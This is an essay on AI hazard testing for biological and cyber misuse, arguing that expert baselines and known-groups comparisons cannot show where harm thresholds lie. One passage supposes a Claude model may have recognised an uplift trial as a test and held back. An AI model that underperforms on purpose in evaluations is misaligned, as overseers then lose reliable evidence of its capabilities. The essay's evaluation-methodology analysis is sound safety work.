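# Why separating known groups does not locate harm thresholds in AI hazard tests

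## Known groups, uplift and thresholds: the basic ideas

A hazard test is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators give an AI model to judge whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI companies and government institutes run these tests before a new model's release, and the companies use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. A raw score means little by itself, so evaluators often compare it with an expert baseline, the score human specialists get on the same test under stated conditions.

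AI models now often beat specialists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, one recent model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols on the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. It is unclear from this result alone whether the model is dangerous.

A test can put people in the right order without showing the score at which danger begins. This is a problem for the first step of the following argument that a model is dangerous. Novices do badly on the test and specialists do well, so the test must work. The model does better than the specialists, so it must know what they know. Specialists know enough to be dangerous, so the model does too. The international report stops short of that conclusion for other reasons, because producing a weapon also takes materials and equipment, and because it is hard to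 measure what people achieve with a model's help.

### Why a test stands in for an attack

Watching attackers work with and without a model would show how much it helps them, but no researcher can arrange this. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, explains that testing directly whether a system can develop a bioweapon would itself be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that running or publishing a study of AI assistance in weapons development may breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and the findings may be harmful to share. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret.

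Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which uses cyberattacks as its worked example, defines these as concrete tasks that evaluators can feasibly run and on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. In biology, the proxy may be a laboratory exercise with harmless material, such as growing low-risk bacteria, or a written exam. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a simple example of a written proxy. Evaluators cannot check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test about part of the process.

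A proxy score is informative only if people who do well on the proxy also do well at the real task. Otherwise, it measures only skill at the proxy. The cyber template suggests that developers support this link with experiments and with expert estimates of how a given kind of attacker would fare on the tasks. That takes a lot of work, and clinical testing offers a check that takes much less.

### Known-groups validation

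Known-groups validation checks whether groups already believed to differ in an ability, trait or illness score in the expected order on a test. Strokengine's *Known groups method*, a page from a stroke rehabilitation resource, describes the standard example of a depression questionnaire. A clinician gives the questionnaire to people known to be depressed and people known not to be, and it passes if the depressed group scores higher on average.

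If the two groups score alike, either the questionnaire does not detect depression or somebody has sorted the people into the wrong groups. If the diagnoses are sound, the questionnaire must be at fault.

Separating two known groups is only weak evidence that a test measures what it is meant to, because groups that differ in one respect nearly always differ in others. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, illustrate this with an extreme hypothetical case from surgery, in which an exam meant to measure stitching in fact measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors are better at both, so they would outscore medical students, and examiners who had only the scores would wrongly take the gap as proof that the exam measured stitching. Cook and Hatala conclude that an expected difference between experts and novices adds little, whereas the absence of one is powerful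 evidence against the test. Medical educators still rely on the comparison. In an earlier review, Cook, Hatala and colleagues found it in 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based exams, and 138 of those 306 offered no other evidence of validity.

Hazard tests are open to the same confusion. Virologists are better than undergraduates at troubleshooting experiments, but they also know more technical vocabulary, have read more papers and probably have more patience with such questions. An exam that rewards any of these will tend to rank virologists first. Comparing models is even less informative, because a stronger model tends to beat a weaker one at almost everything. Finding the two in the expected order therefore hardly narrows down what the test measures. Even a test free of this confusion would only put the groups in order, and the same order fits many different harm thresholds, as a short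 formal argument shows.

### Uplift, cut scores and harm thresholds

Misuse risk depends on what people can do once they have the model. Uplift is how much better a person does with an AI model than the same kind of person does without it. In most studies, the person without the model has ordinary internet access. A model that reproduces a textbook page therefore adds little for someone who could find the page in a minute, even if the model would score well on an exam about it.

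Organisations use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses the word for bad actors and harmful real-world tasks, and Anthropic uses it for weapons risks but doesn't define the method. OpenAI, in a 2024 document, used it for the improvement of one model version over another. OpenAI's usage doesn't involve people, so a reader who missed the difference could mistake a model's better exam score for better results by people using the model.

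*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the gain a non-specialist gets from a model, compared with using public tools alone. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to specify in advance the kind of attacker, the information available without the model, the range of attacks, the scoring criteria and the rule for deciding whether a gain is material. Their non-specialist in biology, for example, has completed at least one relevant college-level course but has no degree in the field.

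Uplift depends on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still held back by limited expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and facilities to put the same information into practice. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. The review therefore recommends separate uplift figures for each kind of user, which makes it doubtful that one score on one test could mark where danger begins for all of them.

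A cut score is any score chosen to divide test takers or models into classes, such as pass and fail. Under the definition in the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) *Assessment Glossary*, people report, interpret or act on scores at or above the cut score differently from scores below it. Anybody can set a cut score, for good or bad reasons. An examiner can fail the bottom tenth of a class, and a company can pick the expert baseline because it is a convenient number.

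A harm threshold is the test score at which a model starts to add an amount of risk judged unacceptable. Choosing a cut score does not determine where that threshold lies. If a company sets its cut score at 50 but the added risk becomes unacceptable at 30, the cut score is too high, however carefully it was chosen.

Education researchers make a similar distinction. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane in separating the passing score, a point on the scale, from the performance standard, the "minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose". The passing score is meant to express the performance standard as a number, but it can do so wrongly. Cizek also insists that all standard setting requires human judgement. Some critics of the field have gone further. Gene Glass argued in 1978 that standards were either "blatantly arbitrary" or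 rested on arbitrary premises.

Setting a harm threshold also requires a value judgement about how much added risk is too much. How much risk a model adds at a given score is a factual question, though a very hard one. An expert baseline settles neither question, because it only shows how specialists score. Dangerous help could begin well below the baseline if a mediocre adviser is enough to get a beginner unstuck. It could also begin far above the baseline, or nowhere on the scale, if the beginner's main obstacle is a lack of equipment and hands-on skill.

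The thresholds that organisations write down are fairly abstract. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* places a capability threshold at the point where someone with the model could do severe harm much more easily than with the tools already available. The paper notes that a word like "meaningfully" needs precise quantification before anyone can design tests around it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes setting a threshold as determining the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and allows evaluators to express that level as a test score, a count of software flaws found from a list, or "high-school level". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, as work to be done.

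### Three questions inside one score

"Has the model become dangerous?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence:

- Does the test measure the skill?
- Does the model have the skill?
- Does that skill, at that level, change what an attacker can do?

Known-groups validation gives only the weak support described above for the claim that a test measures the skill. It gives less support for the claim that a model has the skill, because the groups compared are usually people. A virologist who can explain on paper why an experiment failed has normally spent years in a laboratory, so a high exam score also suggests abilities the exam doesn't test. A model may have reached the same answer another way, so its score may not indicate those abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that cyber test results overstate a model's ability when it has seen the questions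 in training and understate it when evaluators fail to draw out everything the model can do.

A ranking is even weaker evidence of whether the skill changes anything for an attacker. Medical training has a similar problem with tests of lumbar puncture, a procedure in which a doctor takes fluid from the lower spine with a needle. Cook and Hatala imagine a programme that grades trainees on a dummy with a checklist and then decides who may attempt the procedure on a real patient under supervision. They use Kane's framework, which separates the steps from performance to score, from one score to the whole range of test situations, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. More experienced trainees do score higher on the checklist, which Cook and Hatala count as limited evidence about real life. They would also want to see that scores track results with patients, such as adverse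 events and supervisors' ratings, and that complications fall once the programme adopts the test. Because validation applies to the decision rather than the checklist, the existing evidence would not be enough if a board used the same checklist to certify neurologists for independent practice.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies validity theory to machine learning, draws the same distinction between inferring from a score how well a model performs a task and inferring from it what somebody should do. The gap between the two is wider for hazard tests than in medicine, where a trainee who passes a test on a dummy will later use the needle themselves. A model that passes a written test has to work through a person, who must ask the right questions, recognise a good answer and carry it out with the materials and manual skill available. So a test could measure exactly the right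 skill, and the model could have that skill in full, while the attacker got no further than before. A model of middling skill can also supply the one piece of advice that an attacker was missing.

### Rule-out and rule-in

Rule-out means concluding from a low score that a capability is absent, and rule-in means concluding from a high score that it is present.

The same test can be good for ruling out a capability but poor for showing that a model has it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes an example passage about a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which undergraduate novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because the test is much easier than the real work. A score of 60% or above is only minor evidence that the model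 has the skill, so the evaluators have to test further. A score below 60% rules out the skill only if the evaluators made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

*Safety Cases* is more optimistic about rule-in, arguing that developers can easily show that a system has a dangerous capability by having it succeed at an array of proxy tasks. That seems right when the proxies closely resemble the real work. For a written exam, the caution of McCaslin and colleagues looks better founded, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) helps to explain why. Success proves that a system can do at least the task it performed, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. Rule-in also concerns only the model's capability, so a company that has ruled in expert-level troubleshooting still has to find out whether a beginner with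 the model gets further than a beginner with a search engine.

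## Why one ranking fits many thresholds

Whether a beginner gets further with a model than with a search engine is a question about what people achieve, and a ranking of test scores cannot answer it. The argument has four steps:

1. Known-groups validation establishes an order. Experts score above novices, and stronger models score above weaker ones.
2. A harm threshold is a point on the scale. To find it, evaluators have to know how much risk a model adds at each score.
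3. Added risk can rise with the score in many different ways, or not rise at all, while the order stays the same.
4. The order therefore fits many thresholds, and only evidence or assumptions about added risk can choose between them.

### The score-to-uplift curve

The missing piece is the score-to-uplift curve, the relation between a model's test score and the uplift it gives to a stated kind of user on a stated task. If s is the model's score, then

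U(s) = P(the user succeeds with a model that scores s) − P(the same kind of user succeeds without it)

where P stands for probability. If a novice succeeds one time in a hundred alone and nine times in a hundred with the model, the uplift is 8 percentage points.

The harm threshold is the lowest score at which U(s) exceeds what somebody has decided to tolerate. That tolerance depends on more than the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm as attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. A gain of one percentage point might be tolerable for a crime that costs its victims a few hundred dollars, but not for an attack that could kill thousands.

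The curve is meaningful only for a specified user and task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which drew on trial runs with volunteers, concluded that uplift is not well defined by itself and should follow from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker and what they are trying to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure. Each of these could have its own curve, so a model with one score might help a lot with planning and not at all with execution.

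### Three curves for one ranking

Suppose novices average 5% on a hazard test, experts average 25%, and four models score 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. The test easily passes the known-groups check.

Suppose the users are novices attempting some harmful project, and consider three possible curves. On the early curve, uplift begins at a score of 10% and grows by 0.4 percentage points for each further point of score. On the late curve, uplift grows at the same rate but begins at 55%. On the flat curve, there is no uplift at any score, because the novices lack something that advice cannot supply, such as materials or hands-on skill.

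| | Test score | Uplift, early curve | Uplift, late curve | Uplift, flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 30% | 8 points | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 45% | 14 points | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 60% | 20 points | 2 points | 0 |
| Harm threshold if up to 5 points is tolerable | | 22.5% | 67.5% | none |
| Harm threshold if up to 1 point is tolerable | | 12.5% | 57.5% | none |

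The harm threshold could be below the expert baseline or above every model tested, or there could be no threshold. The test scores and the ranking would be the same in all three cases.

Suppose a company uses the expert baseline of 25% as its cut score and tolerates 5 points of uplift. If the early curve is true, the company judges all four models correctly. If the late or flat curve is true, it raises three false alarms. If the company should have tolerated only 1 point and the early curve is true, it makes a worse mistake, because it clears Model A for scoring below the expert baseline when the model already provides too much uplift.

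Testing more experts, novices or models would not help distinguish the three curves, because all three fit any scores those tests could produce. A trial of novices working with Model B would help. If they gained about 8 points, only the early curve would fit. If they gained nothing, the late and flat curves would both still fit.

Both shapes are plausible. The early curve fits a beginner who needs only a mediocre adviser. The late curve has a precedent in software. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), notes that coding agents took off as soon as they were good enough for many real jobs, even though benchmark scores tend to rise predictably. The essay says it is hard, and maybe impossible, to tell in advance where such a jump would come in biology, and calls the link between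 test performance and potential harm "poorly understood". This admission is worth taking seriously because SecureBio generally defends tests of this kind as the best cheap evidence available.

The curve is nearly flat because Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages and multiply the chances of success at each, since an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance at a stage that depends on information and a 1% chance at a stage that depends on hands-on work. The chance of completing both is 0.2%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the total to only 0.8%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. A researcher who reported the ratio instead of the difference would call the same result a fourfold increase, so readers have to check which measure of uplift is being reported.

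Anterola and colleagues do not find this very reassuring. They think the hard stages do offer protection at present, but only temporarily, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening the physical barriers. Attackers may also have several routes through a stage, in which case a chain that models only one underestimates their chances.

### Experts who drew different curves

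Researchers have tried to draw such a curve in cybersecurity, and it looks a lot like the invented example. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had needed. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malware. The researchers told them to start from a 25% chance without a model.

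On average, the estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. But the experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest team 244 minutes, the three experts in one group who gave final estimates put the chance of success at 55% to 60%. The two in the other group both put it at 33%.

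Both groups had the same tasks in the same order. The first group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles and that few people know how to use a model well. If society tolerated an added 20 points, the first group's estimates would put the threshold at or before the fourth task. By the second group's estimates, a model that could solve the fourth task would still be well short of the threshold.

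Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of them from the averages for misreading what was asked. The experts also gave opinions about uplift rather than measuring it, so there is little reason to treat either curve as the true one. Their disagreement is still informative because it was about what a ranking leaves open.

Rankings that include human baselines also don't show where the harm threshold lies. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decision-making, compared people and models on 100 questions about organic synthesis. Undergraduates averaged 31.0% and PhD participants 45.9%. Seven of the eight models beat the undergraduates and none beat the PhD group, though the best two came close, at 43.7% and 43.5%. The scores don't show how much the best model would improve an undergraduate's laboratory work, if at all, or whether it would help nearly as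 much as a PhD chemist.

### What the standard statistics measure

Researchers usually summarise how well a test separates two groups with one of two statistics, and neither contains a term for uplift.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the probability that a randomly chosen expert outscores a randomly chosen novice. The curve plots the share of experts above each possible cut score against the share of novices above it. An area of 0.5 means the test is no better than a coin flip at telling experts from novices, and an area of 1 means that every expert outscores every novice. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical markers, gives a rough scale that rates areas of 0.9 or more as excellent.

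A researcher calculates the area from the novices' and experts' scores alone, without any data on the models or the people who worked with them. In the invented example, the area is therefore the same whether the early, late or flat curve is true.

The area also depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score and dividing by 100 turns 5% into 0.25%, 25% into 6.25% and 60% into 36%, which changes the gaps between the scores but not the area. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on statistical proxies, gives the proof. If a rescaling h preserves the order of the scores, then an expert's score S₁ is greater than a novice's score S₀ exactly when h(S₁) is greater than h(S₀), so the probability that the expert scores higher stays the same. Because the area is the same under every such rescaling, it cannot show where on the scale a threshold belongs. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification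 Metrics* (2022) concludes that the area is not sufficient to assess the choice of a threshold.

The other statistic is the standardised mean difference, often called Cohen's d:

d = (mean score of experts − mean score of novices) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within the groups, combined across both. If experts average 25% and novices 5%, with a spread of 8 points, d is 2.5, which is very large by the usual conventions. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an expert would outscore a novice in about 96% of random pairings.

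Unlike the ROC area, d uses the distances between scores, so an uneven rescaling can change it. But it still describes only the two groups the researcher picked. If the novices were replaced by doctoral students who average 17%, with the same spread, d would fall from 2.5 to 1 even though the test and the models stayed the same. The size of d also need not match the size of the effect on the world. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a treatment that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of 0.1.

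Doctors do use ROC curves to choose cut-offs, so it is worth looking at what they add. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* sets cut-offs for a scan of liver stiffness, which indicates scarring, with a rule from Charles Metz. The best cut-off is the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals

(H / B) × (1 − p) / p

where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the condition, B is the benefit of treating someone who does, and p is the share of patients who have it. Suppose the harm is a quarter of the benefit. If 20% of patients have the condition, the required slope is 1. If 5% have it, the slope is 4.75, which means a stricter cut-off on the same curve. The liver researchers worked through six scenarios and calculated a cut-off for each.

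The ROC curve shows the possible cut-offs, and the choice among them depends on harm, benefit and prevalence. The liver researchers had patients with and without serious scarring, which was the condition they wanted to detect. Hazard tests have a further problem, because their ROC curves compare novices with experts instead of models known to be dangerous with models known to be safe. Nobody has such a collection of models.

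### People alone and people with help

Even if the test is perfect, the comparison between experts and a model has a second gap. Both take the test alone, but uplift is the difference in performance between a person who has help and a similar person who does not.

In the invented example, evaluators know that a novice alone scores 5%, an expert alone scores 25% and Model D alone scores 60%, but they don't know what a novice with Model D would score. The novice could score 60% by copying every answer, 12% by asking vague questions and misreading the replies, or even more than 60% by catching some of the model's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes uplift, which requires only that the person with the system does better than the person alone, from complementarity, which requires that the pair beats both the person alone and the system alone. A novice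 who reached 12% with Model D would have gained 7 points on the test, even though the model alone scores far above the experts. That gain may or may not carry over to the dangerous task.

In cancer research, according to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, a prognostic marker separates patients who will do well from patients who will do badly whichever treatment they get, so it cannot guide the choice of treatment. To choose, a doctor needs to know how much better a patient would do on one treatment than on the other. To estimate this, *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions* uses a randomised trial of 808 women with multiple pregnancies, some of whom received a device meant to prevent complications. Its model includes a term for how each marker changes the effect of the device, which could not be estimated without an untreated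 group. A hazard test on which experts beat novices resembles the prognostic marker because it identifies who does well alone.

In trials, expert-level output has not always come with confirmed uplift. Gupta and colleagues asked non-specialists to write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated some of the plans written with the model as equivalent to expert instruction, meaning the quality that an experienced teacher with a doctorate would provide. Yet the researchers confirmed a material gain over the search engine only in the radiological domain. An evaluator who had looked only at the expert-level ratings would have expected more uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study did not test the practical stages.

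Models may also rank differently by score than by uplift. Anterola and colleagues put three successive Claude models from Anthropic at roughly 35%, 38% and 42% on the VCT. In Anthropic's trials, people with the first of these models scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as people without it, and people with the second scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged the third, which scored highest on the VCT, to be slightly less helpful than the second. The samples were small and the estimates came without margins of error, so the reversal may be noise, or the third model may have recognised the trial as a test and held back. The reversal is weak evidence that uplift fell, but it means that one cannot assume uplift rises whenever the score does.

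### Groups differ in more than the skill

The third gap is confounding. Cook and Hatala imagine a surgical exam that is meant to measure stitching but really measures sterile technique. The exam still separates senior doctors from students.

The problem gets worse when someone uses such an exam to set a threshold. Say that students average 40 and senior doctors 80, and a hospital wants to know the score at which a trainee can safely close a wound. It might choose 60, which separates the two groups neatly. But a trainee who has never held a needle could score 75 by being careful about sterile gloves. No score on this exam can show that a trainee stitches safely, because the exam doesn't measure stitching, yet it separates the two groups as cleanly as if it did.

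Confounding also means that a model and an expert with the same score may not have the same ability. Suppose a hazard test rewards practical troubleshooting and knowledge of the published literature equally. An expert might score 25% through a mixture of the two, while a model scores 25% almost entirely through knowledge of the literature. A beginner who needs practical help would get much more from the expert. Two models with the same score could differ in the same way, so the test would have no single score-to-uplift curve, only a range of possible uplift values at each score.

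Other checks show what a test measures more precisely than comparing groups does. *LabOPBench* gave models the same questions with the wrong photographs, and the average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models were using the pictures rather than just guessing from the text. Comparing undergraduates with PhD participants could not have shown this. Finding no difference between groups is more informative than finding an expected one, so evaluators could also give a hazard test's questions to people who read a lot of biology but have never worked in a laboratory. If they scored like virologists, the test would be measuring knowledge that people can get from reading.

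### "The threshold must lie between them"

Defenders of expert baselines can reasonably reply that experts can do the dangerous thing and novices cannot. A person must therefore become able to do it somewhere between the novice score and the expert score, so the harm threshold has to be in that interval. In the invented example, the threshold would be between 5% and 25%, and Models B, C and D would all be past it. Medical educators reason similarly when they set a pass mark where the score distributions of novices and surgeons cross, as in *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*.

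Some AI evaluators use the upper end of the interval. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends human expert performance as the threshold for troubleshooting biological protocols, and averages the expert baselines of two tests to get an error rate of 41.3%. The report explains that, without comprehensive uplift studies, it has to rely on test performance as a proxy for real-world uplift.

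As stated, the reply works only if the experts could carry out the whole dangerous task, but specialists who take a hazard test have shown only that they can answer its questions. If the task has many stages, a virologist who excels at one may be no better than anyone else at the others. In that case, the upper end of the interval is not a score at which anyone is known to be dangerous.

Even if the experts could do it, the reply still assumes that the test measures what makes them able to. An expert also has years of practice, a working laboratory and colleagues to ask, and a model can get the same score without any of them. If the ability depends on something the test misses, the threshold may be far above 25% or may not exist, as on the flat curve. The assumption is safest for tasks that mostly require knowledge. These include some computer-based tasks, and the reply is a strong one for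 them.

The other assumption is that a model's user gains the ability its score measures. The interval from 5% to 25% describes people working from their own knowledge, and a novice with Model B does not have the knowledge behind its 30% score. The transfer can fail if the user lacks the manual skill to act on a correct answer, and such skill often takes months to learn from experienced scientists, according to the LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examines whether the transfer fails by comparing novices with and without a model.

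A commenter on the post, who learned basic laboratory technique as a high school intern, calls manual skill a "very thin line of defense" and notes that many people have science degrees and some of them hold radical beliefs. This is a fair point, and for such people a model's score may well carry over more fully to practice. But they are not the novices who scored 5%. An attacker with a biology degree might score 15% alone and need only a little help, so that attacker's threshold could be lower than a novice's. Both ends of the interval depend on which people the evaluators tested.

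The transfer can also work better than the reply assumes. If a model that scores no better than novices supplies the one fact a novice is missing, the threshold is below the interval.

When both assumptions hold, the reply narrows the search, but the remaining interval is too wide to decide the case of Model A. When they are doubtful, an expert-level score is still a sensible reason for a company to test a model further. Anterola and colleagues give such a score about the same weight. They call expert-level performance on the VCT "a precondition here, not a trigger" for the biological threshold they would like to set, because models already meet it. The trigger would be evidence of uplift at the stages that currently stop attackers, and they think nobody has yet collected enough of that evidence to set a threshold.

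## Pass marks in clinical education: where groups do yield a cut score

Examiners in clinical education often give a test to a group of beginners and a group of experienced clinicians, derive a pass mark from the two sets of scores, and use it to decide which trainees are ready for the next stage. They do this without waiting for evidence of uplift or anything like it. If this method is good enough for trainees who will put needles into patients, it is fair to ask why an AI company can't derive a cut score from novices and virologists in the same way.

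The usual technique is the contrasting-groups method. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, a 1980 review, Shepard likens it to known-groups validation, except that examiners use the groups to choose a score as well as to check the test. Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi describe how it works in medicine in *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*. The examiner gives the test to novices who ought to fail and experienced people who ought to pass, then draws a bell curve for each group with the same average and spread as its scores. The pass mark goes where the two curves cross. Novices who score above it are false positives, and experienced people who score below it are false negatives.

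### A biopsy test and a fracture simulator

Larsen, Konge and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a theoretical test for ultrasound-guided biopsy competence*, used the method on a written exam about ultrasound-guided biopsy of the head and neck. Seven specialists agreed on the questions, and the final version had 21, each with three possible answers. The novices were 59 medical students who had never done such a biopsy, and the experienced group was 17 senior consultants who did them routinely. The students averaged 13.5 and the consultants 20.0.

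The curves crossed at 18.16, which the researchers rounded to a pass mark of 18. This is well above the midpoint between the two averages, 16.75, because the consultants' scores were bunched tightly near the top while the students' were widely spread. When the researchers resampled the scores 10,000 times, they got a 95% interval of 17.60 to 18.91 for the crossing point. They then applied the mark to everyone, including 27 junior doctors who were partway through an ultrasound course:

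| Group | Average score | Passed at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 13.5 | 8 of 59 |
| Course participants | 17.3 | 17 of 27 |
| Experienced clinicians | 20.0 | 17 of 17 |

The pass mark also depended on how the cut score was rounded. Cizek advises rounding a fractional pass mark up, since someone with 18 correct answers has not reached 18.16. Following that advice would have made the mark 19.

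The biopsy groups overlapped, so some participants scored near the pass mark, but none did in *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*. Twelve first-year residents and eleven experienced surgeons each repaired one simulated wrist fracture. The residents averaged −1.6 points (the simulator deducts points for serious errors) and the surgeons 61.9. The two groups' score curves crossed at 34.0, with every resident below that mark and every surgeon above it.

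As known-groups validation, this result is better than the biopsy test's, but it is weaker evidence of where the mark should be. Nobody scored between the best resident and the worst surgeon, so any mark in that gap would have sorted all 23 people correctly. The crossing point depends entirely on the shape of the curves that the researchers drew across the gap, and its 95% interval is wide, from 23.9 to 44.1. The researchers also think the true mark for clinical proficiency is probably higher, because the surgeons had only about 20 minutes to get used to the simulator and would have scored better with practice.

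The groups also influenced which measures went into the score. The simulator originally recorded 32 measures, and on one of them, the distance between screws and fracture lines, the residents did better than the surgeons. The researchers had a good reason to drop it, since surgeons normally feel for fracture lines and the simulator doesn't let them. But this means the separation between the groups partly results from the researchers' belief that the surgeons were better.

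### Stronger novices, higher pass mark

The pass mark depends on who counts as a novice. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve, with average m and spread s, and let N stand for novices and E for experienced people. The curves cross at the score x where

(1/s_N) × exp(−(x − m_N)² / 2s_N²) = (1/s_E) × exp(−(x − m_E)² / 2s_E²)

On the biopsy test, the students averaged 13.5 with a spread of 3.6, and the consultants averaged 20.0 with a spread of 0.87. These figures put the crossing at 18.15, almost exactly where Larsen and colleagues found it. The course participants averaged 17.3 with a spread of 2.8. Using them as the low group instead of the students, with the same questions and consultants, would move the crossing to 18.6. Rounded in the same way, the pass mark would rise from 18 to 19, and anyone who scored exactly 18 would fail.

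A move from 18.15 to 18.6 stays inside the published interval, but this is not very reassuring, because the interval accounts for chance variation in which students and consultants took part and not for the decision to recruit students. That decision would move the mark in the same direction however many people took the test.

Shepard describes the same problem in school exams, where teachers sort pupils into those who have mastered a subject and those who have not. If strict teachers put borderline pupils in the second group, that group's scores rise, and so does the pass mark. The method can also fail when the groups are too alike. New Jersey once tried it on a mathematics test meant to identify 16- and 17-year-olds who lacked basic skills, and the resulting mark passed every pupil. The weakest pupils may have already left school, leaving a group labelled as failing that consisted of pupils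 who would have been borderline elsewhere.

### What the crossing point assumes about errors

A pass mark set where the two groups' score curves cross minimizes the sum of two error rates, the share of novices who pass and the share of experienced people who fail. If the examiner raises the mark slightly, the height of each group's curve at that point determines what share of that group newly fails. The heights are equal at the crossing, so a small move in either direction doesn't reduce the total.

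An examiner who stops there has therefore treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps unintentionally, and most patients would disagree. If passing an unprepared trainee is three times as bad as failing a competent one, the examiner should multiply the novice curve by three before looking for the crossing. On the biopsy figures, that moves the mark from 18.15 to 18.6, the same shift as recruiting stronger novices. If it is ten times as bad, the mark is 19.2. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that examiners may move the mark for such reasons. Shepard doubts that anyone can give a precise ratio, and suggests that officials try two-to-one and three-to-one and see how the pass rates change.

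Small groups make the error rates hard to trust. Jørgensen and colleagues re-examined a study in which 11 trainees and 10 experienced doctors performed two colonoscopy cases on a model of the colon. On the first case, one trainee passed and no experienced doctor failed, so the observed error rates were 9.1% and zero. The bell curves for the same people implied 2.7% and 6.4%. On the second case, the experienced doctors' scores varied so much that seven of the ten fell below the mark, although the method assumes that all of them should pass.

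### Why the method suits a clinic better than a hazard test

Despite all this, the method is defensible in clinical education, for two reasons.

The first is that belonging to the experienced group is close to meeting the standard being certified. Hospitals already trusted the consultants in the biopsy study to do biopsies. A trainee who passes knows roughly as much about the procedure as they do, which is what the exam is supposed to certify. Examiners who worry that experience is a poor guide to competence can choose a different group, such as doctors with good results.

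Larsen and colleagues still make only limited claims for their pass mark. They did not compare scores with performance on real biopsies, and eight students with no experience passed. They want examiners to use the test for certification only in combination with an assessment of practical skill.

The other reason is that examiners can find out when they are wrong. A trainee who passes too easily goes on to supervised work, where a senior doctor can see them struggling and step in. One who fails unfairly can usually resit the exam. Shepard makes this point about classrooms, where a teacher who moves a pupil on too early soon notices, and can raise the pass mark if it keeps happening. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, from the American test maker ETS, similarly treats a cut score as open to revision when it is not serving its purpose.

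A harm threshold has neither advantage. Evaluators have no models known to be dangerous or safe to contrast, only people, so the crossing point falls between two levels of human knowledge. On the invented hazard test, novices average 5% and experts 25%, with a spread of 8 points in each group. When the spreads are equal, the curves cross halfway between the averages, at 15%. If the evaluators recruit doctoral students who average 17% instead of novices, the curves cross at 21%. A model that scores 18% is above the first mark and below the second, though it would give an attacker the same help in both cases. The confounding that Cook and Hatala describe weakens the comparison further.

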